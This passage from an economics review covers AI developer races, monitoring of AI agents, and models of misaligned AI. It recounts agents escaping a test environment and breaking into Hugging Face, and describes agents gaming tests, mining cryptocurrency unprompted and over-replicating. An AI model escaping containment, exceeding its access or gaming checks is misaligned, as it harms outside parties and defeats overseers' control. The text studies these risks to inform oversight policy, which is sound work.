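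The model is less suited to rare disasters. An extra agent adds output in proportion to the share of work checked, $s$, and drains resources in proportion to $(1-\tau)(1-s)$. If one unit of checked work produces one unit of output and firms check 20% of work, agents do more harm than good only when $\tau$ is below 0.75. If firms check half of the work, agents never do more harm than good. That conclusion can't be right for an agent with a small chance of causing a loss many times larger than anything it produces.

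### Speed against safety among developers

Developers make a similar choice before anyone buys their systems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. The model assumes that being first is extremely valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whoever caused it.

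Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, which is 100 units. One more unit of speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points if there are two equal firms, and by about 0.8 points if there are five. Small firms therefore gain more from added speed than large firms do, and they put less into safety.

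If there are enough firms, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 400, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Winning is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, while losing to a rival is worth −0.3 × 400 = −120. Each firm would therefore rather win than lose, even though both would prefer that nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related race in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's comparison.

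The catastrophe cancels out completely only if a firm's own participation doesn't change the risk. In the example, a firm with an even chance of winning expects −85 from racing. It would still race if staying out cut the risk to 25%, because it would then expect −100 from staying out, but not if staying out cut the risk to 20%, which would raise that figure to −80. A leading developer whose withdrawal would slow the whole field may therefore have more reason to hold back than a minor one.

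Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few enough firms that AGI has a positive expected value for the winner, extra resources make it safer. Above that number, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A cautious public project can also help by encouraging private firms to slow down. A firm's commitment to move carefully can help too if rivals believe it, and can leave every firm better off, which gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation that binds all of them.

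Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that these policies improve welfare only in some environments. The case for fewer firms is weaker if new entrants bring new money instead of dividing a fixed pool, or if safety work also makes systems more useful. Having fewer firms would probably also raise prices for customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci) finds that competition can cause premature deployment when moving first is an advantage, but that firms may instead wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

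### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI both developed and owned the agents, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

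| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders in charge don't recognise the wider problem, and testing later resumes |
| July 11 | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
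| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects their activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert came at least seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs, and three days after the victim, Hugging Face, had told the public. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face's monitoring protected the company itself and helped limit the damage that OpenAI's agents did.

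Both companies bore costs. Hugging Face lost control of some private data and had to contain and investigate the intrusion. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not agreed to either request by July 27. Delangue wanted the computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences, so the $100 million isn't an estimate of the damage. The agents also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI said that its customers' data and products were unaffected, but it paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It described the cost as significant but gave no figure.

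There is now a legal dispute over who should bear the loss. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and wants a court order against similar conduct in future. OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

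The incident fits the externality argument because an outsider suffered the intrusion. It fits less well with the idea that OpenAI had correctly calculated that monitoring wasn't worth the cost. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Extending the existing monitoring to these tests was probably cheap compared with months of delayed research, so it seems more likely that OpenAI underestimated the risk. OpenAI now requires this monitoring when it gives tools, in training or testing, to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The owner in the earlier example would make the same change if it raised its estimate of the risk from 2% to 4%.

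An automated monitor would apparently have worked here, although OpenAI made that judgement afterwards, knowing what had gone wrong. This is also some evidence against the view of Catalini and colleagues, who expect using AI to check AI to produce mostly false confidence because the checker will share the blind spots of the system it checks.

More monitoring would not have fixed everything, because OpenAI's staff had seen some of the behaviour in May and the warning didn't lead to an adequate response. If the owner in the earlier example acted on only half of its alerts, monitoring would prevent 40% of accidents instead of 80%. Its value to the owner would fall to $8,000. Its value to society would fall to $40,000, still more than the $30,000 it costs. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is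 false. That rule makes monitoring more valuable but also adds to its cost, because false alarms that take longer than 30 minutes to resolve stop useful work.

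## Do market prices restrain an AI that its owner cannot control?

Prices may give some help to an owner who can't control how an AI agent uses its computing capacity. If agents across the economy divert capacity from useful work, the capacity still doing useful work becomes scarce and therefore more profitable. An agent that gives some weight to its owner's profit then has more reason to work. Pinter modeled a whole economy to see how far prices restrain agents in this way, and found that the restraint can fail when diverting capacity also puts every firm at risk.

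Nobody in this model lacks information. The owner knows its agent's objective, and the agents correctly predict how much capacity other agents will divert. Similar diversion has happened in practice. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training used processors to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to.

### The agent's choice

A firm gives its agent $A$ units of computing capacity. The agent spends $a$ on useful work and diverts $b$ to an unauthorised task, so $a + b = A$. In Pinter's running example the firm makes software, and the unauthorised task is getting code past the tests without solving the underlying problem. The agent chooses $b$ to maximise

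$$m(X)\,\Pi(a) + \psi \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right).$$

The first term is the firm's income. $\Pi(a)$ is its profit when the agent does $a$ units of useful work and the owner then hires the most profitable number of workers. $X$ is total diversion in the economy, and $m(X)$ is the share of income that firms expect to keep at that level of diversion.

The second term is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. The weight $\psi$ measures how much the agent cares about this reward, so a larger $\psi$ means a more misaligned agent. The scale $b_0$ determines how quickly the opportunities run out. Once the agent has diverted $b_0$ units, another unit earns it half as much as the first did.

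An agent that diverts anything at all does so until the two uses of capacity are equally attractive at the margin:

$$m(X)\,\Pi'(a) = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}.$$

The agent's choice depends on how the income the firm would expect to keep from one more unit of useful work, at current wages, compares with the reward from diverting that unit. If the income is larger even when the agent diverts nothing, the agent works full time for its owner. An agent can therefore have a misaligned objective and never act on it.

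Diversion also endangers people outside the firm. Pinter assumes that a common loss, which hits all firms together, occurs with probability

$$q = 1 - e^{-\xi X},$$

where $\xi$ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. If $\xi$ is 0.2, diverting a tenth of a unit creates a 2% chance of a loss. If $\xi$ is 5, it creates a 39% chance. An agent might damage systems outside its own firm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or a disruption at one firm might spread to others through shared software. When the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction $\rho$ of output, so firms expect to keep $m = 1 - (1-\rho)q$ of their income. Each firm is tiny, so its agent ignores its own effect on $X$.

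### Why diversion makes the remaining work more valuable

The agent acts first, and the owner then hires workers. The total number of workers in the economy is fixed. If agents everywhere divert more, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers at the old wage. The wage then falls until everyone has a job again.

In equilibrium, output is $Y = Ta^{\gamma}$, where $a$ is useful AI capacity, $T$ reflects productivity and the size of the workforce, and $\gamma$ is the percentage by which output rises when $a$ rises by 1%. Workers receive a fixed share $\ell$ of output. In Pinter's first example, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and $\ell$ is 0.4. If agents everywhere halve their useful work, output and the wage fall by 13%, and the value to a firm of one more unit of useful capacity rises by 74%. This rise in value restrains agents because the more they divert, the more each of them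 gives up by diverting another unit.

Pinter calls this price discipline, but most of it would operate without any change in market prices. If only one agent halved its useful work, the wage would not change, but the value of another useful unit to that firm would still rise by 59%, because the firm would have fewer of them. The fall in the wage, which workers bear, accounts for the remaining rise, from 59% to 74%.

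As AI takes over more work, wages matter less to firms, so the wage effect is a weaker restraint at a given level of diversion. But useful AI work also becomes more profitable, because it can replace labour in more tasks. In one example, Pinter reduces the share of tasks that need people from 65% to 55% and holds AI capacity fixed. Output rises by 5% and the wage falls by 11%, while diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. If automation also led firms to install more AI, the additional capacity could offset that fall in diversion.

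### Why a shared risk weakens the restraint

When total diversion rises, a common loss becomes more likely and firms expect to keep less of what they earn. This reduces the agent's reward for useful work but not its reward for passing tests, so it diverts more. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, because an agent that expects others to divert a great deal has little reason to earn income that its firm will probably lose.

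This feedback requires the common loss to reduce the firm's income by a larger proportion than the agent's other reward. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the agent's choice would not change, although diversion would still endanger everyone. Pinter's assumption seems reasonable when the other reward is a test score, since damage to the economy doesn't change the result of a test a program has already passed. It is less convincing when the reward is money or more computing power, which a disaster could also take away.

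Pinter proves that there is always at least one equilibrium, and that there is only one if

$$\frac{\xi(1-\rho)(A+b_0)}{4(1-\gamma)} < 1.$$

The condition is easier to meet when the risk responds little to diversion (small $\xi$), the loss is mild ($\rho$ near 1) and returns to useful AI diminish quickly (small $\gamma$). It is sufficient but not necessary, so an economy that fails it may still have only one equilibrium, and can have at most three.

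Pinter's example with three equilibria sets $A = T = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $\ell = 0.4$, $b_0 = 0.1$, $\psi = 0.023$, $\xi = 5$ and $\rho = 0.01$, which makes the left side of the condition 1.70. The table gives the three levels of diversion, and the other columns are calculated from the model's equations. The last two columns show what a firm gains from one more unit of useful capacity, before and after allowing for the expected loss.

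| Share of capacity diverted | Probability of a common loss | Share of income firms expect to keep | Output before any loss | Value of another useful unit before the loss | Value after the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% | 86% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 83% | 18% | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 0.87 | 99% | 2% | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.02 |

The three rows differ only in the agents' expectations; the economy and the agents' objective are the same. From the first row to the last, scarcity makes useful capacity about five times as valuable, but the share of income that firms expect to keep falls by a factor of nearly 40.

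The middle equilibrium, 0.35, is unstable if agents expect whatever level of diversion their last expectations produced. In that case, expectations that start below 0.35 move to 0.03, and those that start above it move to 0.87. Pinter warns that this describes how expectations might update, and that the model does not explain how an economy would move between equilibria.

A small change in the agents' objective can also have a large effect. As $\psi$ rises, diversion in the good equilibrium grows gradually until that equilibrium disappears at a $\psi$ of about 0.0272. The equations imply that diversion then jumps from about 15% of capacity to about 90%. Lowering $\psi$ back to 0.027 would not necessarily reverse the jump, because the bad equilibrium survives until $\psi$ falls below about 0.0167. To be sure of reversing it, owners would have to make their agents much better aligned than they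 were before the jump.

However, the example is extreme because it assumes that a common loss destroys 99% of output and that diverting 10% of capacity makes such a loss 39% likely. If the loss destroyed half of output, the left side of the condition would be 0.86, and the only equilibrium would have about 2% of capacity diverted. In the model, owners also cannot do without AI, because a firm with no useful AI capacity produces nothing. Owners who could return to older methods would probably switch their agents off long before losing 87% of their capacity.

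### Do firms install too much AI?

The calculations so far take capacity as fixed. Pinter next lets owners choose how much to install before the agents act. Each owner knows how much its own agent will divert, but takes the wage and the common risk as given, because one small firm can't change either.

When all firms expand together, the results are worse than each owner expected. Firms compete for the same workers and bid up the wage, which makes useful work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity. The extra diversion also raises the common risk, which makes people more likely to suffer the loss and encourages still more diversion. Pinter proves that a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off if agents divert anything and the feedback from risk is weak enough for the equilibrium to be stable.

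In his numerical example, the market installs one unit of capacity and agents divert 34% of it. The last bit of capacity costs 0.200 per unit, measured in welfare. Owners expect to gain the same amount from it, but society gains only 0.141. Welfare is highest at 0.86 units, so the market installs about 16% too much.

According to the formulas, the higher chance of a loss accounts for about three-quarters of this gap of 0.059, the wage effect for a fifth, and the extra diversion that the risk induces for only 5%. Overinvestment here is therefore mostly an ordinary externality, like pollution. If owners commit to hiring before their agents act, they take account of how hiring changes the agents' behaviour, so the wage effect disappears from the investment calculation while the two risk effects remain.

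A loss can temporarily restore some restraint. In a multi-period version of the model, households invest part of their income in new AI capacity, and agents initially divert 10% of the stock. After a loss of 20% of income, households can afford 20% less capacity for the next period. With useful AI scarcer, agents divert only 7.5% of the remaining stock, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. The diverted share and the probability of loss rise again as households rebuild the stock.

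#### Two sectors

In a market with two sectors, firms in one of them can install too little AI. Suppose consumers buy a product that combines software with a device, and the agents in the software sector divert much of their capacity away from useful work. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so software agents gain more from useful work and divert less. Device makers receive nothing for improving the behaviour of agents they don't own, so they ignore this benefit when deciding how much AI to install.

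In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25%. Adding a unit of capacity in software increases total diversion by 0.63 units and reduces welfare, while adding a unit in devices reduces total diversion by 0.02 units and increases welfare. The market therefore installs too much AI in software, where agents divert more, and too little in devices.

Pinter then varied the weights that agents put on the unauthorised task. Expanding device capacity still raised welfare in 25 of 27 cases, though total diversion fell in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, useful production grew enough to outweigh the greater risk.

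The result is more sensitive to other assumptions. In the example, device agents have almost nothing to gain from diversion, because their reward for diverting another unit halves once they have diverted 0.0001 units. If the reward halved only after 0.03 units, expanding device capacity would reduce welfare. The benefit also disappears if buyers can easily substitute devices for software, because scarcity then no longer raises software's value enough to draw its agents back to work. With the example's labour share, this happens once a 1% rise in the relative price of software reduces relative demand for it by at least 3.5%.

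The obvious policy is to charge for AI capacity and return the revenue to households. In the example, a small charge on software alone raises welfare, but a charge on devices alone lowers it. An equal charge on both raised welfare in all 27 cases, which is useful because a regulator might not know which sector's agents divert more. But a charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity benefits households only as much as a 0.047% increase in consumption.

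### One controller for many firms

The basic model assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk. That is doubtful if many firms rent their AI from the same provider. Pinter therefore considers $N$ controllers, each of which runs the agents of an equal share $\alpha = 1/N$ of all firms and maximises its clients' combined income and test scores. If every controller makes the same choice, the condition for diversion becomes

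$$\frac{\psi}{b_0+b} = m\,\frac{\gamma Y}{a}\left[1 - \ell\alpha + \frac{\alpha(1-\ell)\,e\,a}{\gamma}\right],$$

where $e$ is the proportional fall in the share of income that firms expect to keep when total diversion rises by one unit.

The term $-\ell\alpha$ makes diversion more attractive. A large controller knows that useful AI work raises demand for labour and therefore the wages that all its clients pay. It holds back some useful work to keep wages down, much as a dominant employer may hire fewer people to pay them less. The last term makes diversion less attractive, because the controller also knows that diversion endangers all its clients' income, a risk that tiny independent agents ignore.

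Either effect can be larger. With Pinter's parameters of $A = T = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $\ell = 0.4$, $b_0 = 0.1$, $\psi = 0.12$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and no common risk, solving the condition gives diversion of 33% with very many controllers and 49% with only one. With the same parameters but $\xi = 1$, so that diverting a tenth of capacity creates a 10% chance of losing half of income, having one controller instead of very many reduces diversion from 38% to 24%.

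A concentrated AI industry could behave better or worse than a fragmented one, depending on how much common risk there is. For it to behave better, the controller must take into account the income its clients keep. A controller of any size that cared only about test scores would have no reason to reduce the risk.

### Monitoring by one firm and by all firms

Pinter also lets owners pay for monitoring. The owner already knows its agent's preferences and uses monitoring to make diversion less rewarding, whereas buyers in the inspection game used it to find out whether the seller had skipped safety work. In the software example, the owner might add hidden tests so that the agent gets less credit for code that only appears to work. Monitoring of intensity $s$ reduces the weight on the unauthorised task from $\psi_{\text{base}}$ to $\psi_{\text{base}}e^{-s}$, and its cost rises with the square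 of $s$.

Firms ignore the protection that their monitoring gives to others, which leads them to monitor too little, but they also overestimate what monitoring will achieve once other firms monitor more too, which pushes the other way. Each owner calculates how much useful work it would recover at the current wage. If all firms monitor more, useful work expands, firms compete for workers and the wage rises. Useful work then becomes less profitable, so agents return less capacity to it. The higher wage itself only moves income from owners to workers, but the money spent on monitoring is a real cost, and it recovers less useful work than the owners expected.

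If there were no common risk, this would be the only difference between the private and social value of monitoring, and people would be better off if all firms cut their monitoring slightly. With a common risk, monitoring also makes a loss less likely, so the same cut could leave people better or worse off. In Pinter's numerical example, where agents divert 37% of capacity and a loss would halve income, the formulas imply that somewhat more monitoring would raise welfare. They also imply that it would lower welfare if the risk were less than about a quarter as sensitive to diversion as in the example.

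When firms have chosen the most profitable combination of capacity and monitoring, a small increase of $\Delta s$ in monitoring costs as much as $(b_0 + b)\Delta s$ units of capacity. A firm can therefore shift money from capacity to monitoring without spending more in total. In the numerical example, an increase of 0.01 in monitoring replaces 0.0054 units of capacity.

If the common risk stayed the same, this swap would leave useful work unchanged, because with better monitoring the agent's whole loss of capacity comes out of diversion. Output and wages would also stay the same, so the wage effect that undermined the case for more monitoring would not arise. But less diversion lowers the common risk, so people face a smaller expected loss and agents move a little more capacity into useful work. Welfare rises whenever there is some common risk and the equilibrium is stable. In the example,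 the gain per unit of monitoring is about twice as large as when firms add monitoring and keep all their capacity.

No single firm has a reason to make this swap. Each has already chosen its best combination, so a small change leaves its own profit about the same, and the benefit goes to everyone else. A rule requiring firms to spend a little more of their AI budgets on monitoring could help, but the proof covers only small changes from the market outcome, so it doesn't show how large the shift should be.

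### The parameter exercise

Whether any of this matters in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. He collected three answers from each. The models had to imagine 10,000 identical software firms in Britain, each using an AI coding agent for 1,000 hours a year, and estimate

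- the share of capacity the agents would divert if there were no common risk,
- the probability of a common loss, destroying at least 5% of output, if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and
- the share of income people would keep if that loss occurred.

Pinter put each answer's central estimates into the one-sector model. All twelve sets gave a single equilibrium, with diversion between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and a loss probability between 0.1% and 1.3%. The left side of the uniqueness condition was at most 0.02, far below 1. The estimates imply a $\xi$ about 20 to 100 times smaller than in the example with three equilibria, and losses that leave people with 80% to 90% of their income, compared with 1% in that example.

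The low diversion figures come almost entirely from the language models' answers. In one of Gemini's answers, diversion without common risk was 6.5%, and the economic model raised this to 6.63%. Across the twelve answers, the feedback from risk added no more than 0.13 percentage points. The exercise shows that the feedback hardly matters if the risks are as small as they are in these answers, but it can't establish whether they are.

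The answers also varied by model. Those from Claude and GPT led to diversion of 1.0% to 2.1%, and those from Gemini and Grok led to 4.1% to 6.6%. Part of the reason may be that the answers were based on different meanings of diversion. Some took it to mean manipulating tests inside a firm, and others included actions that affected shared systems. Pinter couldn't verify the exact versions and settings of the models, and some answers mention earlier messages even though each was supposed to come from a fresh conversation.

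Twelve answers from language models provide much less information than twelve independent estimates. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked two models from different companies for numerical estimates to use in statistical analyses. The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and the two models, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions.

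Models can also give similar answers to a question that divides human experts. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), 241 models estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for AI researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably reproducing their training data, including published polls of experts. If Pinter's respondents did something similar, their agreement that a common loss is unlikely adds little to what people had already written.

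The less optimistic answers give quite different results. In two of the 36 scenarios that respondents also supplied, the model gives loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%, though each scenario still has only one equilibrium. Pinter constructed a case with three equilibria using values within the ranges that a single GPT answer gave. No respondent proposed that combination, and the exercise provides no basis for estimating how likely it is.

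A real measurement would record how much capacity agents divert at actual firms, and how this changes when owners alter the agents' rewards or when wages and prices move. The nearest existing data are probably Gray Swan's cheating rates, but those count runs instead of capacity, so they can't be used directly in Pinter's equations. They also differ so much between models that a single estimate for all AI agents may not be very informative.

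### Private information and choice of provider

Pinter leaves two important features of AI markets for later research, one of which is private information. The owners in his model know exactly how misaligned their agents are, but real owners don't. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that agentic AI disrupts people's reliance on experts to understand what they can't understand themselves. If so, hiring an expert may not make a real owner as well informed as the owners in the model. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to design incentives for agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. In its framework, an agent can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks, so an owner has to give it a reason to reveal what it can do.

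The model also leaves out a choice among AI providers. Owners decide how much AI to install but can't switch to a provider whose agents divert less. Pinter suggests that switching could restrain diversion alongside prices, and it might restrain diversion more than prices do if owners are as well informed as his model assumes. An owner who knew every agent's $\psi$ would pay more for an agent with a lower one, and providers would compete to supply it. This competition would break down if buyers couldn't tell agents apart, the case that the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes study.

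## What happens when AI systems copy themselves and buyers cannot tell them apart?

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study an economy in which AI systems help make more AI systems. Small errors appear when machines copy their software, without anyone intending to deceive, and some of these errors lead a machine to make more copies of itself than its owner wants. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers can read every machine perfectly, the only outcome that can withstand such errors is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

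The paper has circulated since 2023, when Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggested that rising costs or better contracts between people and machines might weaken the result. The proofs below follow the January 2024 version. Ely used the same abstract for a June 2025 lecture in Oxford, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025). Pinter cites a later version, dated 10 December 2025, and describes it as a model of self-propagating software under natural selection, a description that also fits the January 2024 version.

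### Machines, electricity and consumption

A machine uses electricity to produce output and lasts for one period. Each unit of output can become one new machine or one unit of consumption goods. The total supply of electricity is fixed at 1. If the economy has $H$ machines, it must set aside $H$ units of output each period to replace them, and people consume the rest.

Ely and Szentes assume constant returns to scale, so firm size does not matter and each firm can be treated as a single machine. A machine that uses $e$ units of electricity produces output $f(e)$. Each additional unit of electricity adds less output than the last, and output has an upper limit.

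They leave $f$ general. For a worked example, take

$$f(e) = \frac{4e}{1+e},$$

which has a maximum of 4. (This function breaks one of their technical conditions, that the first units of each input are infinitely productive. The results below hold for it anyway, and no function could meet that condition for machines while also capping what a machine can produce.) If all machines share the electricity equally, the possible economies look like this:

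| Machines | Electricity per machine | Output per machine | Total output | Needed for replacement | Left for consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

One unit of machines is best for people. More machines would raise total output, but by less than the cost of replacing them.

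A competitive equilibrium, which Ely and Szentes call a Walrasian equilibrium, is a set of prices and choices at which supply equals demand and nobody, taking prices as given, gains by choosing differently. They begin with an economy that people run themselves, where each firm decides how much electricity to use and how to divide its output between machines and consumption goods. If the price of consumption goods is 1, the price of a machine must also be 1, because firms would make only machines if it were higher and only consumption goods if it were lower. In the example, electricity also costs 1 per unit. A firm pays 1 for its machine and 1 for electricity, and sells one new machine and one unit of consumption goods for a total of 2. It makes no profit, so no firm wants to enter or leave.

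This equilibrium gives people as much consumption as the economy can provide, even though each firm maximizes only its own profit. It is an instance of the first welfare theorem, which holds that competitive equilibria are efficient under certain conditions. Ely and Szentes ask whether the equilibrium is still efficient when software takes over one of the firm's two decisions.

### What the software decides

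In the machine economy, the firm still chooses how much electricity its machine gets, but the machine's software determines how output is divided between copies of the machine and consumption goods. The software specifies a number $h$, and the machine makes $h$ copies of itself before it makes any consumption goods. With $e$ units of electricity, it makes $\min\{f(e), h\}$ copies and $f(e) - \min\{f(e), h\}$ consumption goods. The copies have the same software and therefore the same $h$.

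The aligned machine has $h = 1$. It replaces itself and uses the rest of its output for what people want. In the example, a machine with $h = 1.1$ uses one unit of electricity to make 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumption goods. It is misaligned but does not malfunction, since it does exactly what its software specifies. A machine with $h = 0.9$ is also misaligned, but it makes less than one copy, so such machines become rarer every generation.

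Ely and Szentes use copying as a simplified picture of any AI-run production that promotes the spread of AI. The literal case would be robots that build robots, but they also have in mind the use of AI to train AI. In their introduction, they recall the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a system with the sole goal of making paperclips seizes all of the world's resources. No machine seizes anything in their own model. Firms buy the machines, sell their output and can unplug them at any time, which Ely and Szentes describe as a best case for people. The software also does not respond to prices and cannot change its plan. They argue that more sophisticated software would only have more ways to spread.

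### Evolutionary stability

Biologists call a population stable if no mutant can spread through it. Ely and Szentes apply the same test to a competitive equilibrium. They suppose that a copying error gives a different $h$ to a few machines, too few to change prices. In equilibrium, each ordinary machine leaves exactly one successor, because the supply of new machines has to equal the demand. The equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no variant leaves more than one successor on average, generation after generation, since a variant that did would outgrow the ordinary machines.

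*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that selection can favour alignment when people accurately direct their support to the systems that have helped them. In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine's survival depends only on how many copies it makes and how much electricity those copies get, and firms allocate the electricity based on what they know. Ely and Szentes consider three assumptions about what firms know, and people cannot edit the software under any of them.

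### If buyers can read every machine

Suppose first that everybody knows every machine's $h$. Machines with different software then trade at different prices, like different models of car.

Ely and Szentes prove that every competitive equilibrium is now efficient. Suppose firms used machines with $h$ above 1. Each machine has to leave exactly one successor, but a machine that would otherwise make more than one copy stops at one only if it gets so little electricity that its total output is 1. It would then make no consumption goods, so firms could not afford to pay anything for electricity. But if electricity were free, some firm could buy an aligned machine, give it plenty of electricity and sell the consumption goods at a profit, so this cannot be an equilibrium. Machines with $h$ below 1 cannot be used in equilibrium either, because they never replace themselves.

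Whether the efficient equilibrium is stable depends on the prices of machines that nobody is making yet. Let $p$ be the price of a machine with some $h$ above 1, and $w$ the price of electricity. A firm that buys the machine pays $p$ for it and sells each of its copies for $p$. If the firm provides enough electricity for the machine to finish copying, its profit is

$$ph + [f(e) - h] - p - we = [f(e) - 1 - we] - (h-1)(1-p).$$

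The first bracket on the right is what an aligned machine would earn, which is never more than zero in equilibrium. The last term is an extra loss whenever $p$ is below 1. Anyone who buys an over-copying machine at a price between 0 and 1 therefore loses money, and using less electricity doesn't avoid the loss.

That leaves the two extreme prices. At a price of 1, the firm breaks even on an extra copy because the copy sells for as much as the consumption good it displaced. The machine then gets as much electricity as any other, makes more than one copy, and spreads. An economy in which all machines cost 1 is therefore efficient but unstable, even though everyone can see which machines are misaligned.

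At a price of 0, the copies are worth nothing to the firm. A machine with $h = 1.1$ would make 0.9 consumption goods from electricity that costs 1, so its owner leaves it unplugged and it makes no copies. If all over-copying machines have a price of 0 and the rest a price of 1, no variant can spread. Ely and Szentes use this argument to prove that an efficient and stable equilibrium exists.

The price has to be very low for this to work. Once an owner has the machine, what it paid no longer matters, and it will run the machine at full power if the copies sell for more than $(h-1)/h$. This threshold is about 0.09 for a machine that makes 10% too many copies and about 0.01 for one that makes 1% too many. So the closer an over-copying machine is to being aligned, the lower the price of copies has to be before its owner switches it off.

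Buyers' expectations can support such a price. A machine that makes 1% too many copies produces 0.99 consumption goods with electricity that costs 1, and so do all its descendants. They can cover their costs only by selling more machines of the same kind. These machines can be worth 1 if buyers expect other buyers to pay 1 for them, rather like an asset in a bubble, but are otherwise worthless. Readable software makes possible a set of prices at which misaligned machines can't cover their costs, but the theorem doesn't show that a market would settle on those prices.

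### If all machines look alike

Now suppose nobody can observe a machine's $h$, not even the firm that sells it or the firm that runs it. Even an honest seller then has nothing to disclose. All machines trade at one price, and each firm gives its machine the amount of electricity that suits the kind it expects to have.

There are two kinds of competitive equilibrium. In one, all machines are aligned and the economy is efficient. The price of a machine can then be anything, because each firm buys one and sells one.

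That equilibrium is unstable. A machine with $h = 1.1$ gets one unit of electricity like every other machine and makes 1.1 copies. If one machine in a million has this fault, the faulty machines will equal the original population in number after about 145 generations. Machines that made only copies would double in number every generation and reach that size in 20 generations.

The firm that owns the faulty machine has little reason to object, and it passes most of the problem on to whoever buys the copies. If machines cost 1, its 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumption goods sell for 2, the same as its neighbours earn. At a machine price of 0.5 it would earn 1.45 instead of 1.5, but in this version of the model it cannot trace the shortfall to the machine and respond by using less electricity.

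#### The economy without consumption

The other equilibrium has no consumption. In the example, three units of machines each use a third of a unit of electricity to make one unit of output, which becomes one copy of the machine. Total output is 3, 50% more than in the efficient economy.

Any equilibrium where $h$ is above 1 must have this outcome for the market to clear, because a machine that prioritizes making more than one copy over consumption can leave exactly one successor only if it runs out of electricity while still copying.

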